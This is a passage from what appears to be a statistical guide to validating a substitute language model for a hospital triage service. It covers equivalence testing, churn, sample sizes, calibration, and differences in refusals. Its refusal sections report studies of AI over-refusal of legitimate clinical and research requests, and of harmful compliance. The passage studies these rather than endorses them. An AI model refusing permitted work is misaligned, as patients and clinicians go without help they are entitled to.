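Each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting wrongly. The hospital declares equivalence only if both tests reject, so its risk of approving a substitute outside the margin is also at most 5% (*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, 2026).

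The hospital can reach the same conclusion from the 90% confidence interval. The models are equivalent within the margin if the whole interval lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, one end for each test.

A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two tests. It suits the hospital's main concern, because it isn't a problem if the substitute catches more urgent messages. The two-sided version suits quantities for which a change in either direction can do harm, such as the share of messages that go to nurses. A rise in that share may overload the staff, and a fall leaves more messages unread. The table shows how the verdicts can differ with a margin of two points.

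| 90% interval for the difference, in points | Is a difference detectable? | Equivalent? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to +1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −1.0 to +4.0 | No | No | Yes |
| −12.1 to +0.1 | No | No | No |

The result in the second row occurs in practice, though it may look odd. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model with GPT-4o mini on a five-point rating scale. The interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, excluded zero but lay inside the margin of 0.25 that the researchers had set. The models probably differed, but by too little to matter under that margin.

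### Counting the items on which the models disagree

Both models answer the same messages, so the hospital can pair their results. For the 100 urgent messages above, the pairs look like this:

| | Substitute right | Substitute wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Validated model right** | 80 | 10 |
| **Validated model wrong** | 4 | 6 |

Churn is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, here 14%. The net difference, d, is one kind of disagreement minus the other, here four minus ten, or −6 points. The standard error of the net difference is √((churn − d²) / n), where n is the number of items, which gives 3.7 points. If the hospital treated the scores as results from two unrelated sets of messages, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and the hospital would need a larger test to reach the same conclusion.

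The hospital can pair the results only if it has stored each one with the message it belongs to. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports outcomes for 5,000 items under each of two test conditions, but these were not linked across the conditions, so its equivalence test had to use three pairs of whole runs. The paper describes the result as merely suggestive.

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the items on which the two models disagree. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to detect damage from changes that make a model cheaper to run. If the changed model is no worse, it should lose about half of the disagreements. The test calculates the probability that it would then lose at least as many as it did. In the hospital example, the chance of losing ten or more out of 14 is 9%, half the earlier figure, because this test counts only results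 in which the changed model does worse.

With enough items, this test can detect very small drops in score. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark items, in its original form and in several lower-precision versions. One of these versions scored 0.79 points lower than the original, a drop that would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tries. For a larger Llama model, the test detected a drop of only 0.29 points. High churn alone did not indicate damage. Another version of the smaller model changed the result on 8.7% of items but did not score lower overall.

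Passing McNemar's test does not show that a model is non-inferior. Kübler and colleagues point out that a model that barely passes may still be slightly worse. A model that fails may also be good enough for the hospital, since a drop of 0.3 points would mean about one more missed urgent message a month. The hospital could use McNemar's test as an alarm after a host updates its software, and a non-inferiority test to approve a substitute.

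### How much churn to expect

Singh collected public item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net score difference of 2.2 points. Even pairs with identical scores usually had some churn. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 geography questions, each version correctly answered 34 that the other got wrong.

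Most of these comparisons were too small to show either equivalence or a difference. Among compressed versions that volunteers had made of 2023-era models, 4.9% passed an equivalence test with a two-point margin, 26.5% had a detectable difference, and the remaining 69% showed neither. Newer versions from a commercial vendor did better, with 17.2% passing and 6.1% detectably different, but 78% still showed neither.

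Churn was even higher relative to the net difference when Singh compared two compressed versions with each other. Singh made the two 4-bit versions with a gap of 0.58 points by compressing Qwen2.5-7B with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested them on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On average, only the GPTQ version solved 9.12% of the problems and only the AWQ version solved another 8.54%, for a total churn of 17.66%. Both methods use a sample of text to tune the compression. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher.

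Singh audited 16 published equivalence claims, none of which had a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave only a measured result. None of the sources released item-by-item results for the relevant tasks, so outsiders could not calculate the churn. Having too few test items was a less common problem. Of the eleven claims that gave enough information for Singh to assess this, ten had enough items for a two-point margin. Singh does not call any of the claims false.

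Each of Singh's pairs consists of two versions of the same model. A substitute is often a different model, and the evidence suggests that churn is higher in that case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference between two models with similar accuracy p is roughly p(1 − p). When the accuracies are equal, this variance is the churn. Two models that are each 90% accurate would disagree on about 9% of items, and two that are each 80% accurate on about 16%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark where Singh's uncompressed models typically scored 49%, the rule predicts about 25% churn between different models, compared with a median of 14% for Singh's compressed versions.

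Other studies give figures in the same range. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), when two models answered the same factual and mathematical questions, one was right and the other wrong about 20% of the time. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) report that leading models answered 16% to 38% of the questions differently in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The MMLU-Pro figures are upper limits on churn because they include questions that both models got wrong in different ways.

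A newer version of a model may still perform differently from the old one on many questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive versions of two open models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. Yet performance changed reliably on 21% of the questions between the Llama versions and 28% between the Qwen versions, and many of these changes were for the worse.

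### How many items a test needs

Singh's formula for the number of test items is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / m²

The 1.645 limits the risk of a wrong approval to 5%. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so a substitute whose true difference is zero will pass four times out of five. With 12% churn and a margin of two points (0.02), the result is 1,855 items. Halving the margin quadruples the number to 7,420.

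Singh presents this count as the requirement for two-sided equivalence, but it is only large enough for a non-inferiority test. For equivalence, the substitute has to pass two tests, and when the true difference is zero, it can fail either one. To keep the overall chance of failing at 20%, it can fail each test only 10% of the time, so the usual formula uses 1.282 instead of 0.842, which raises the requirement to about 2,570 items. With 1,855, an identical substitute would pass only about 60% of the time.

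Singh correctly explains in Appendix E.1 that the other number in the formula should be 1.645, rather than the 1.960 of an ordinary two-sided test, because each of the two tests runs at the 5% level. Singh adds in another appendix that using 1.960 would have inflated every count by about 27%, but does not discuss the power term in either appendix. The correction does not change Singh's finding that ten of the eleven assessable claims rested on enough items, because all ten had far more than the minimum.

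The table gives the requirements for a two-point margin, rounded to the nearest five.

| Churn | Where it might apply | Non-inferiority | Two-sided equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Different models, both 90% accurate (Wang's rule) | 1,390 | 1,925 |
| 12% | Singh's median for compressed versions | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 16% | Different models, both 80% accurate (Wang's rule) | 2,475 | 3,425 |
| 20% | Pairs of models in *Masked by Consensus* | 3,090 | 4,280 |

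These counts hold only if the true difference is zero. If the substitute is really one point worse, only one point of the margin is left, and the hospital needs four times as many items to show non-inferiority. If the substitute is one point better, the hospital needs fewer than half as many. A pilot with a few hundred messages would give a rough idea of both the churn and the difference before the hospital commits to a full test.

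Only urgent messages count as items for a claim about missed urgent messages. The hospital receives 300 of these a month, so 1,855 is about six months' worth and 2,570 is more than eight. A random sample of all messages would need about 62,000 to include 1,855 urgent ones.

The hospital can instead enrich the test set by taking every urgent message from several years of archives and adding only as many routine ones as it needs. Overall accuracy on such a set means little, because the mix is artificial. The catch rate among urgent messages and the false-alarm rate among routine ones are still valid if the hospital takes all the messages of each kind or a random selection of them. Picking out the difficult ones would change the catch rate.

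The messages should also date from before the service's launch. Since then, nurses have read only what the validated model passed to them, so the records contain almost none of the urgent messages it wrongly filed. On those records, the validated model would seem never to make the dangerous error, and any substitute would look worse than it is. If there are too few older messages, the hospital can have nurses read a random sample of the filed messages.

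### Choosing the margin

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions against reference answers. Eight models from different developers had average scores within three points of each other on a 100-point scale. All 28 pairs of these models were equivalent with a five-point margin, but only 24 were with a three-point margin. The eight models' answers also deviated from the reference answers by 78% to 81% on average. Equivalence to one of them would therefore not be a reason to use a substitute, because an equivalence test supports a safety claim only if the validated model is itself good enough.

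Researchers often set the margin by convention. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses three points out of 100, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) also uses a fifth of a standard deviation, partly because half that margin would have required impractically large samples. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) set a margin of ten points before comparing models' accuracy on puzzles in English and Korean. At the hospital, a ten-point margin would allow 30 more missed urgent messages a month, though it may be reasonable for comparing accuracy on puzzles.

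Such conventions are based on the spread of the scores or the cost of the test, but a safety margin has to be based on how much harm is acceptable. The hospital could use its assurance case to set the margin. If the case accepts up to 36 missed urgent messages a month and the validated model misses 30, the substitute may miss six more, which gives a margin of two points. If the validated model misses 36, there is no room for a margin, and the substitute has to be better.

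A margin that is small for a common error can be large for a rare one. An increase of two percentage points is modest for a miss rate of 10%, but it would triple a rate of 1%. The margin must also be smaller than any effect that would matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* acknowledges this problem in its own test. Its margin of five points equalled the smallest effect the researchers were looking for, so a finding of equivalence did not rule that effect out.

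The hospital should write the margin down before it sees any results. Otherwise it can always find one that the substitute passes.

### Requiring every property to pass

Two models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared models that marked about 1,000 short answers as acceptable or not. DeepSeek made 159 errors and Qianwen made 169, a difference in accuracy of about one percentage point. But DeepSeek rejected 73 acceptable answers, while Qianwen rejected 125. At the hospital, a substitute model could similarly miss many more urgent messages but raise fewer false alarms, so that its overall accuracy barely changed.

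Errors can also shift between groups of people while the total stays the same. Yang and Wang simulated two automated annotators that searched medical notes for side effects of a drug. The annotators were 93.6% and 93.8% accurate, but one mostly overlooked side effects in treated patients and the other in untreated ones. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the study's scale, but the first annotator's labels gave an estimate of 0.37 and the second's gave 1.43.

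The hospital therefore needs a separate margin and test for each property that its safety claim depends on, such as missed urgent messages, false alarms and errors made with high confidence. It may also need them for particular groups of patients or kinds of message, especially those likely to be rerouted.

Testing more properties does not increase the risk of a wrong approval, provided that the substitute has to pass every test. A substitute that is unacceptable on one property can be approved only if it passes the test for that property by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The hospital can therefore run each test at the 5% level, although it would need a stricter level if passing one of several tests were enough.

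The drawback is that good substitutes will fail more often. If five tests each have 80% power and their results are independent, a substitute identical to the validated model passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 96% power per test, and therefore roughly 80% more items in each. Real test results tend to be related, which reduces the problem, but testing many properties still requires a large test set. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* shows how demanding a long list of properties can be. It compared exam questions written by two developers' models with questions from the SAT, a US university admissions test, one quality criterion at a time. Ten criteria failed under every condition, and six passed or failed depending on which model acted as judge and how the researchers matched the questions.

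### Random variation between runs

Some of the churn between two models is noise that would also appear if the validated model were run twice. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with random word choice switched off, and 1.3% of items still changed between right and wrong. When they changed the software or the hardware, between 2.4% and 2.8% changed. With moderate randomness, about 20% of the MMLU-Pro questions changed from run to run, as many as between some pairs of different models. The hospital should measure how much the validated model's results change between runs before it attributes disagreements to the substitute.

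Repeating the test can also reduce the number of messages needed. Wang divides the variance of a comparison into a part from the choice of questions, which shrinks only with more questions, and a part from the randomness of the answers, which shrinks when the tester averages several answers to each question. On a benchmark of 164 programming tasks, the smallest difference that a typical comparison could detect was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

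Averaging repeated answers could help the hospital, which can buy more computing time but cannot obtain more urgent messages. On a mathematics benchmark that Wang studied, randomness in the answers typically accounted for at least four fifths of the variance. If the same were true of the hospital's messages, averaging five answers from each model would reduce the number of urgent messages needed from 1,855 to about 670. The saving would be much smaller for a model that runs with little randomness, as many sorting services do. If the validated model is about to be retired, the hospital has to collect its repeated answers before then.

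Finding out which messages a substitute handles worse also requires running each message several times. In Cacioli's data, comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

The program that marks the answers can also introduce error by wrongly marking down a substitute with a different style. Singh rescored one model's answers to mathematics problems with two standard filters, which extract the final answer from the text. Accuracy was 23.2% with one filter and 56.6% with the other, because the stricter filter rejected answers with a dollar sign in front of the number. The hospital should test with the same extraction code that its service uses, because a substitute whose labels that code cannot read would also fail in service.

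### Rare, severe errors

Equivalence tests work poorly for very rare, serious errors, such as filing away a message about a poisoned child before anyone reads it. If neither model makes the error during the test, there is no churn, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The substitute would then pass with any margin, even if the test used only ten messages.

A direct bound on the substitute's own error rate is more useful. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is approximately 3/n (the rule of three). After 300 poisoning messages without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1%. If the hospital receives 20 such messages a month, that would be an average of up to 2.4 errors a year.

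The hospital would need about 3,000 messages without an error to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. One failure raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of messages tested. The trials also have to be independent and typical of real messages. Rewording one message 300 times, or running it 300 times, mostly tests that one case. Deliberately difficult messages are good for finding failures, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary traffic.

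Few organisations will have enough real cases to bound the rate of a severe error this tightly. The hospital would do better to rely less on the model, for example by adding a fixed rule that sends every message mentioning poison or an overdose to a nurse. It can test that rule once and keep it when the model changes.

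## Differences in what the models refuse

A model can also fail by declining to answer. Suppose the hospital adds an assistant to answer written questions from staff and patients. If the substitute refuses more often than the validated model, some of these people will go without help, and if it refuses less often, it may give advice that the validated model would have withheld.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier

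A model can decline a request in its own words because its developer trained it to. A classifier outside the model can also block the request or cut off the answer, even when the model would have answered in full. Claude's API marks a classifier block with a stop reason, but monitoring software can't tell a refusal in the model's own words from any other answer. Because providers can retune classifiers separately from the model, the results of a refusal test apply only to the model and classifiers in place on the date of the test.

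It is often hard to tell from outside which of the two has happened. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, put 2,450 specialist exam questions to Fable 5 through the API and got 305 refusals. Of these, 266 were empty, but 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, which suggests that a filter stopped an answer the model was already giving. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, collected 2,223 refusals from four Claude models and found that 99.8% gave a safety policy as the reason. They take this uniformity as a sign of filtering with a few standard messages, so they treat their figures as describing Anthropic's whole service rather than the models' weights alone.

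Besides direct refusals and full answers, Weidener and colleagues count partial answers, which leave out important parts of the task, and indirect refusals, which address a narrower or altered version of it. On their riskiest research prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused directly 6% of the time and gave partial answers 64% of the time, so counting only direct refusals would make it look almost fully compliant.

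In a service that only assigns labels, excessive caution may appear as a wrong label. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tested models that check treatment recommendations for cancer specialists. It defines "clinical over-refusal" as failing to label a recommendation "partially supported" when it needs expert review. This includes calling the recommendation either unsupported or fully supported. The hospital should count these errors separately, because calling it fully supported shows too little caution.

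### Missing answers and unwanted answers

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, and harmful compliance means answering a request that the model should have declined. A substitute can be worse than the validated model on either or both.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared 20 models on 610 invented conversations about mental health. Fable 5 refused three and Opus 5 refused ten, with no overlap. Fable 5's refusals all concerned Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions. Six of the conversations Opus 5 refused were written as if by clinicians, including one from a psychiatrist who wanted a template for a patient's notes and one from someone drafting a reply to a patient with stimulant side effects. In another of the ten, a 35-year-old father asked whether his chest pains were stress or a reason to see a doctor, and Opus 5 returned an empty response.

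The effect of a substitution depends on its cause, although the numbers here are small. Opus 5 would have answered all three conversations that Fable 5 refused, which are the ones it would receive in safeguard fallback. In failover, it would have received all 610 conversations and refused ten, compared with Fable 5's three.

The harm from a refusal also depends on who receives it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines how users and mental health professionals perceive refusals and warns that a badly designed one can add to a person's distress or make it harder for them to get care.

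Too few refusals can be as serious as too many. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on medical questions with counterfactual treatments or evidence. An automated check of 1,600 answers found no refusals, even to potentially hazardous questions, and the evidence often misled the models. If a hospital's validated assistant declines to tell patients that they can stop a medicine, a substitute that answers removes a protection the assurance case may depend on.

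Refusal rates can differ greatly between models from different developers. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse and ran each one five times. All four Claude models refused every time, but Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. A company that fails over from Claude to either of these models would lose almost all of this protection unless it added its own filters.

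### The same refusal rate on different requests

Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 past questions to both models.

| | Substitute answers | Substitute refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Validated model answers** | 900 | 40 |
| **Validated model refuses** | 40 | 20 |

Each model refuses 60 of the 1,000 requests, or 6%, but on 80 requests one model refuses and the other does not. McNemar's test would detect no difference in the refusal rates, because each model is the only one to refuse in 40 of those 80 cases. The models would also pass an equivalence test on the refusal rate with a margin of two percentage points, since the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to +1.5 points. With the same two rates, the number of disagreements could be anywhere from 0, if both models refused the same requests, to 120, if their refusals never overlapped.

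To interpret the table, the hospital can first have clinicians decide which requests the assistant should have answered. Suppose they judge that it should have declined 30 of the 1,000. The validated model declined 26 of these and the substitute declined 20, so the number of harmful requests answered rises from four to ten. Among the 970 harmless requests, the validated model refused 34 and the substitute refused 40. Both models refused 60 requests in total, but the substitute made more errors of both kinds.

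Breaking the table down by topic shows where the differences are.

| Topic | Requests | Both refuse | Only validated model refuses | Only substitute refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and doses | 300 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Poisons and infections | 100 | 8 | 26 | 2 |
| Mental health | 150 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Everything else | 450 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The refusal rate triples on questions about medicines, from 10 in 300 to 30 in 300, and falls on questions about poisons and infections, from 34 in 100 to 10 in 100. These changes largely cancel out in the total, but a ward pharmacist would notice the extra refusals on medicines within days.

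Clinicians should also rate how serious it would be for each request to be refused, because requests on the same topic can differ greatly in importance. Of the 24 questions about medicines that only the substitute refuses, 20 might be requests for a simpler version of a leaflet and four might be about how quickly to reduce the dose of a sedative. The hospital could reasonably accept losing the first 20 and still reject the substitute because of the other four. Clinicians should rate the requests before they see which model refused which.

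An average refusal rate can hide differences between user groups. *HealMed* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. The model refused 0.44% overall, but none in English, six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2%) in Zulu. With so few refusals, the exact rates are uncertain.

Refusal rates can also differ between groups because the groups ask about different things. If the assistant refuses a larger share of messages at night, the reason may be that more of those messages concern overdoses. The hospital can check this by calculating the refusal rate within each topic for day and night separately, then averaging both sets of rates over the same mix of topics. Any remaining difference between the two averages is not due to the mix of topics.

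### An audit of over-refusal and harmful compliance

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 models with downloadable weights refused safe requests and answered unsafe ones. They used four collections of prompts, including OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests with similar wording. Llama 2, for example, refused a safe XSTest request about how to "kill", or stop, a Python process. Two of the 21 models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, were also used to label more than seven million responses as refusals, safe answers or unsafe answers.

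The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. The two rates had almost no correlation across the models (−0.03). A high over-refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a substitute will withhold dangerous answers. The table gives some of the results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
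|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behaviour is more stable within a family of models than between families. If so, a company could reduce its risk by choosing a substitute from the validated model's family. Their data support that conclusion well for Qwen, where three generations refused between 2.7% and 3.3% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a collection about social groups. The support is weaker for Llama, where over-refusal on the same prompts went from 6.6% in Llama 2 to 17.1% in Llama 3, then down to 8.6% in Llama 3.1. The large Llama 3.3 also behaves quite differently from the small Llama 3 in the table above. The family effect was not statistically significant in their test, which is unsurprising with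 so few generations.

*RefusalBench* contains an even clearer exception. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts, counting a prompt as refused if the model refused it in most of five runs. Opus 4.7 refused those and 23 more, 21 of which concerned ordinary human proteins. On all the prompts in this harmless category, the refusal rate rose from 33% for Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7. The match between 4.5 and 4.6 was therefore a poor guide to what 4.7 would refuse.

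Models can also refuse the wrong things. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 that experts designed as threats. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks but from 1% to 62% on the threats.

The results of a harmful compliance audit depend heavily on which judge is used. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. A researcher checked 50 cases on which the judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. These counts can't both be right, because they total 88 and the researcher could agree with only one judge in each case. The hospital should use the same judge for both models and have clinicians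 review the borderline answers.

### Refusals that change from run to run

The audit ran each prompt once with random word choice switched off. A service that uses some randomness may refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. With three runs per prompt, 82% of model-prompt pairs showed no failure, and most of the models looked similar. Broadwater then ran each prompt 20 to 100 times, depending on the temperature. Some prompts produced both refusals and unsafe answers under identical settings, and models with similar benchmark scores differed in their failure rates by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs.

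Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran four small models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings each. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the response changed at least once among refusal, partial answer and full answer. Even with random word choice switched off, responses to 5% to 12% of the prompts changed. Some of these changes occurred because the judge occasionally labeled identical text differently. Responses to requests for copyrighted material were the least stable, and responses to requests about self-harm were the most stable. All the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may be more stable.

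Because of this instability, a single model compared with itself could produce the hospital's paired table. If a model always answers 820 of the 1,000 requests and randomly refuses each of the other 180 a third of the time, two runs would, on average, both refuse 20 requests (180 × ⅓ × ⅓), and each would refuse another 40 that the other answered (180 × ⅓ × ⅔). These are the numbers in the table above. As with accuracy, the hospital first has to measure how often the validated model's results differ between runs, here by running the whole set at least twice.

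The number of further runs depends on what the hospital wants to know:

- **The average refusal rate.** One run per request is enough if there are many requests. Broadwater argues that shallow testing underestimates risk, but this is true of finding unstable prompts, not of the average, which a single run of each prompt estimates without bias. New requests improve the estimate more than repeats do.
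- **The usual decision on each request.** For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time with random word choice off, but 90.3% at the highest temperature. Three runs raised the second figure to 94.8%.
- **Rare failures on severe requests.** If a substitute wrongly answers a request in 10% of runs, three runs will miss the problem 73% of the time (0.9³). It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and 59 if the failure rate is 5%.

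The hospital could run a few thousand ordinary requests twice and perhaps 100 severe ones 30 times on each model, at the temperature setting its service uses. To measure harmful compliance, it would also have to add requests that the assistant should decline, since the random sample of 1,000 contained only 30.

### When the substitute is meant to answer

In safeguard fallback, the substitute is meant to answer requests that safeguards blocked the first model from answering. A test that required the two models to refuse equally would therefore reject a system working as its developer intended.

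Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why Opus 5 can answer biology requests that are blocked for Fable 5. Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Harmful and legitimate requests often look alike, since vaccine makers grow dangerous pathogens and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier that catches nearly all the harmful requests will therefore also catch many harmless ones. Opus 5 has less biological capability, so it can answer the blocked requests with less risk, and legitimate users still get some help. Anthropic describes its safeguards as matched to each model's capabilities, and Opus models have their own safeguards.

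The argument depends on the substitute staying below a dangerous level of capability in the blocked field, not just being weaker than the first model. Anthropic therefore has to make the case again whenever it changes the substitute, as it did when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 for biology. It also has to show that the substitute's own safeguards can handle an unusually high share of harmful requests.

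The main objection is that false alarms move legitimate professional work to a weaker model. In July 2026, Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 17% of the questions in a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and 42% of a set about images of diseased tissue. On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, many of them inherited metabolic disorders in children, while Opus 4.8 refused none. The researchers were puzzled that no blocked request had gone to Opus 4.8, which they took as a departure from Anthropic's description. This was probably because fallback is off in the API unless the customer configures it. With fallback on, the refused requests would have gone to another model.

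Anthropic accepts much of the objection. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The classifier also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. The August 2026 update narrowed this margin and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, with the largest gains expected for everyday health questions and clinical work. That figure covers all of Anthropic's products, so the refusal rates on Okonkwo and colleagues' exam questions may have fallen by a different amount. Requests about virology, toxicology and drug design still fall back.

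For researchers in those fields, the objection remains strong. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist who works on a Lassa fever vaccine supports biosecurity safeguards but argues that they should work consistently across AI systems and that they may burden some parts of the world more than others. Opus 5 is safer for biology requests because it is less capable at biology, which also makes it less useful to the vaccine researcher. Anthropic addresses this by giving verified professionals access to models with looser safeguards, but an organisation that gains such access then has a new configuration to validate.

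Anthropic's reasoning is about misuse and does not show that the substitute is good enough for a customer's task. Suppose the hospital validated its message-sorting service on Fable 5 with fallback off. A blocked message came back without a label, so a nurse read it. If the hospital then turns fallback on, Opus 5 labels the message, and the service may file it without a nurse reading it. Anthropic would consider the message safe for Opus 5 to handle, but the hospital would lose the nurse's check on the messages about poisons and infections that the classifier tends to block.

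## Differences in calibration and decision thresholds

The hospital's service files a message without anyone reading it if the model labels it routine with a confidence of at least 0.9. A substitute can be just as accurate as the validated model but give different confidence scores, so the service will file different messages unread.

### Measuring calibration

If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Testers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is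 better for both measures, and zero is the best possible score.

A service that checks only low-confidence answers also needs right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

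The table compares three invented models that each label the same 83 of 100 difficult messages correctly. For model A, the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Labels at 0.9 or above | Wrong labels among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 on 60 messages (57 right), 0.70 on 40 (26 right) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 60 | 3 |
| B | 0.99 on the same 60, 0.92 on the other 40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 100 | 17 |
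| C | 0.83 on all 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A and B rank the messages identically, but B is overconfident, so a service with a cut-off of 0.9 would act on all of B's labels, including the 17 wrong ones. C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which labels to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero.

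A real model may behave much like model C. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), models tried to prove research-level results in theoretical computer science and estimated whether a checker would accept each proof. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest calibration error, about 2%, but the checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so giving every proof a low confidence would have produced a similar calibration error. A model can also rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) tested small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint during a conversation. The model that ranked the moments best had an ECE of 0.30, seven times that of the best-calibrated model.

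### Where a confidence figure comes from

For a one-word label, a service can use the token probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to "routine" compared with "urgent", if the provider releases them. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) got no usable token probabilities from the 19 language models they used through commercial APIs, which included models from the GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini families. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines would lose these probabilities when it failed over to one of those services.

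The service can instead ask the model to state its confidence, which works with any model, but the figures often cluster near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100 out of 100. In one test condition, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5, but only 83% were right. Fable 5's figures were more spread out.

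A third source is agreement between samples. The service asks the same question several times and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. This multiplies the cost, and the share can take only a few values. With five samples, a cut-off of 0.9 requires all five to agree.

These sources can give different results for the same model. For GPT-4o mini on one set of factual claims, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.38 for token probabilities and 0.17 for agreement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost the same ECE for stated confidence (0.036) and agreement (0.043), but agreement had more than twice the resolution, meaning accuracy differed much more between its high and low values.

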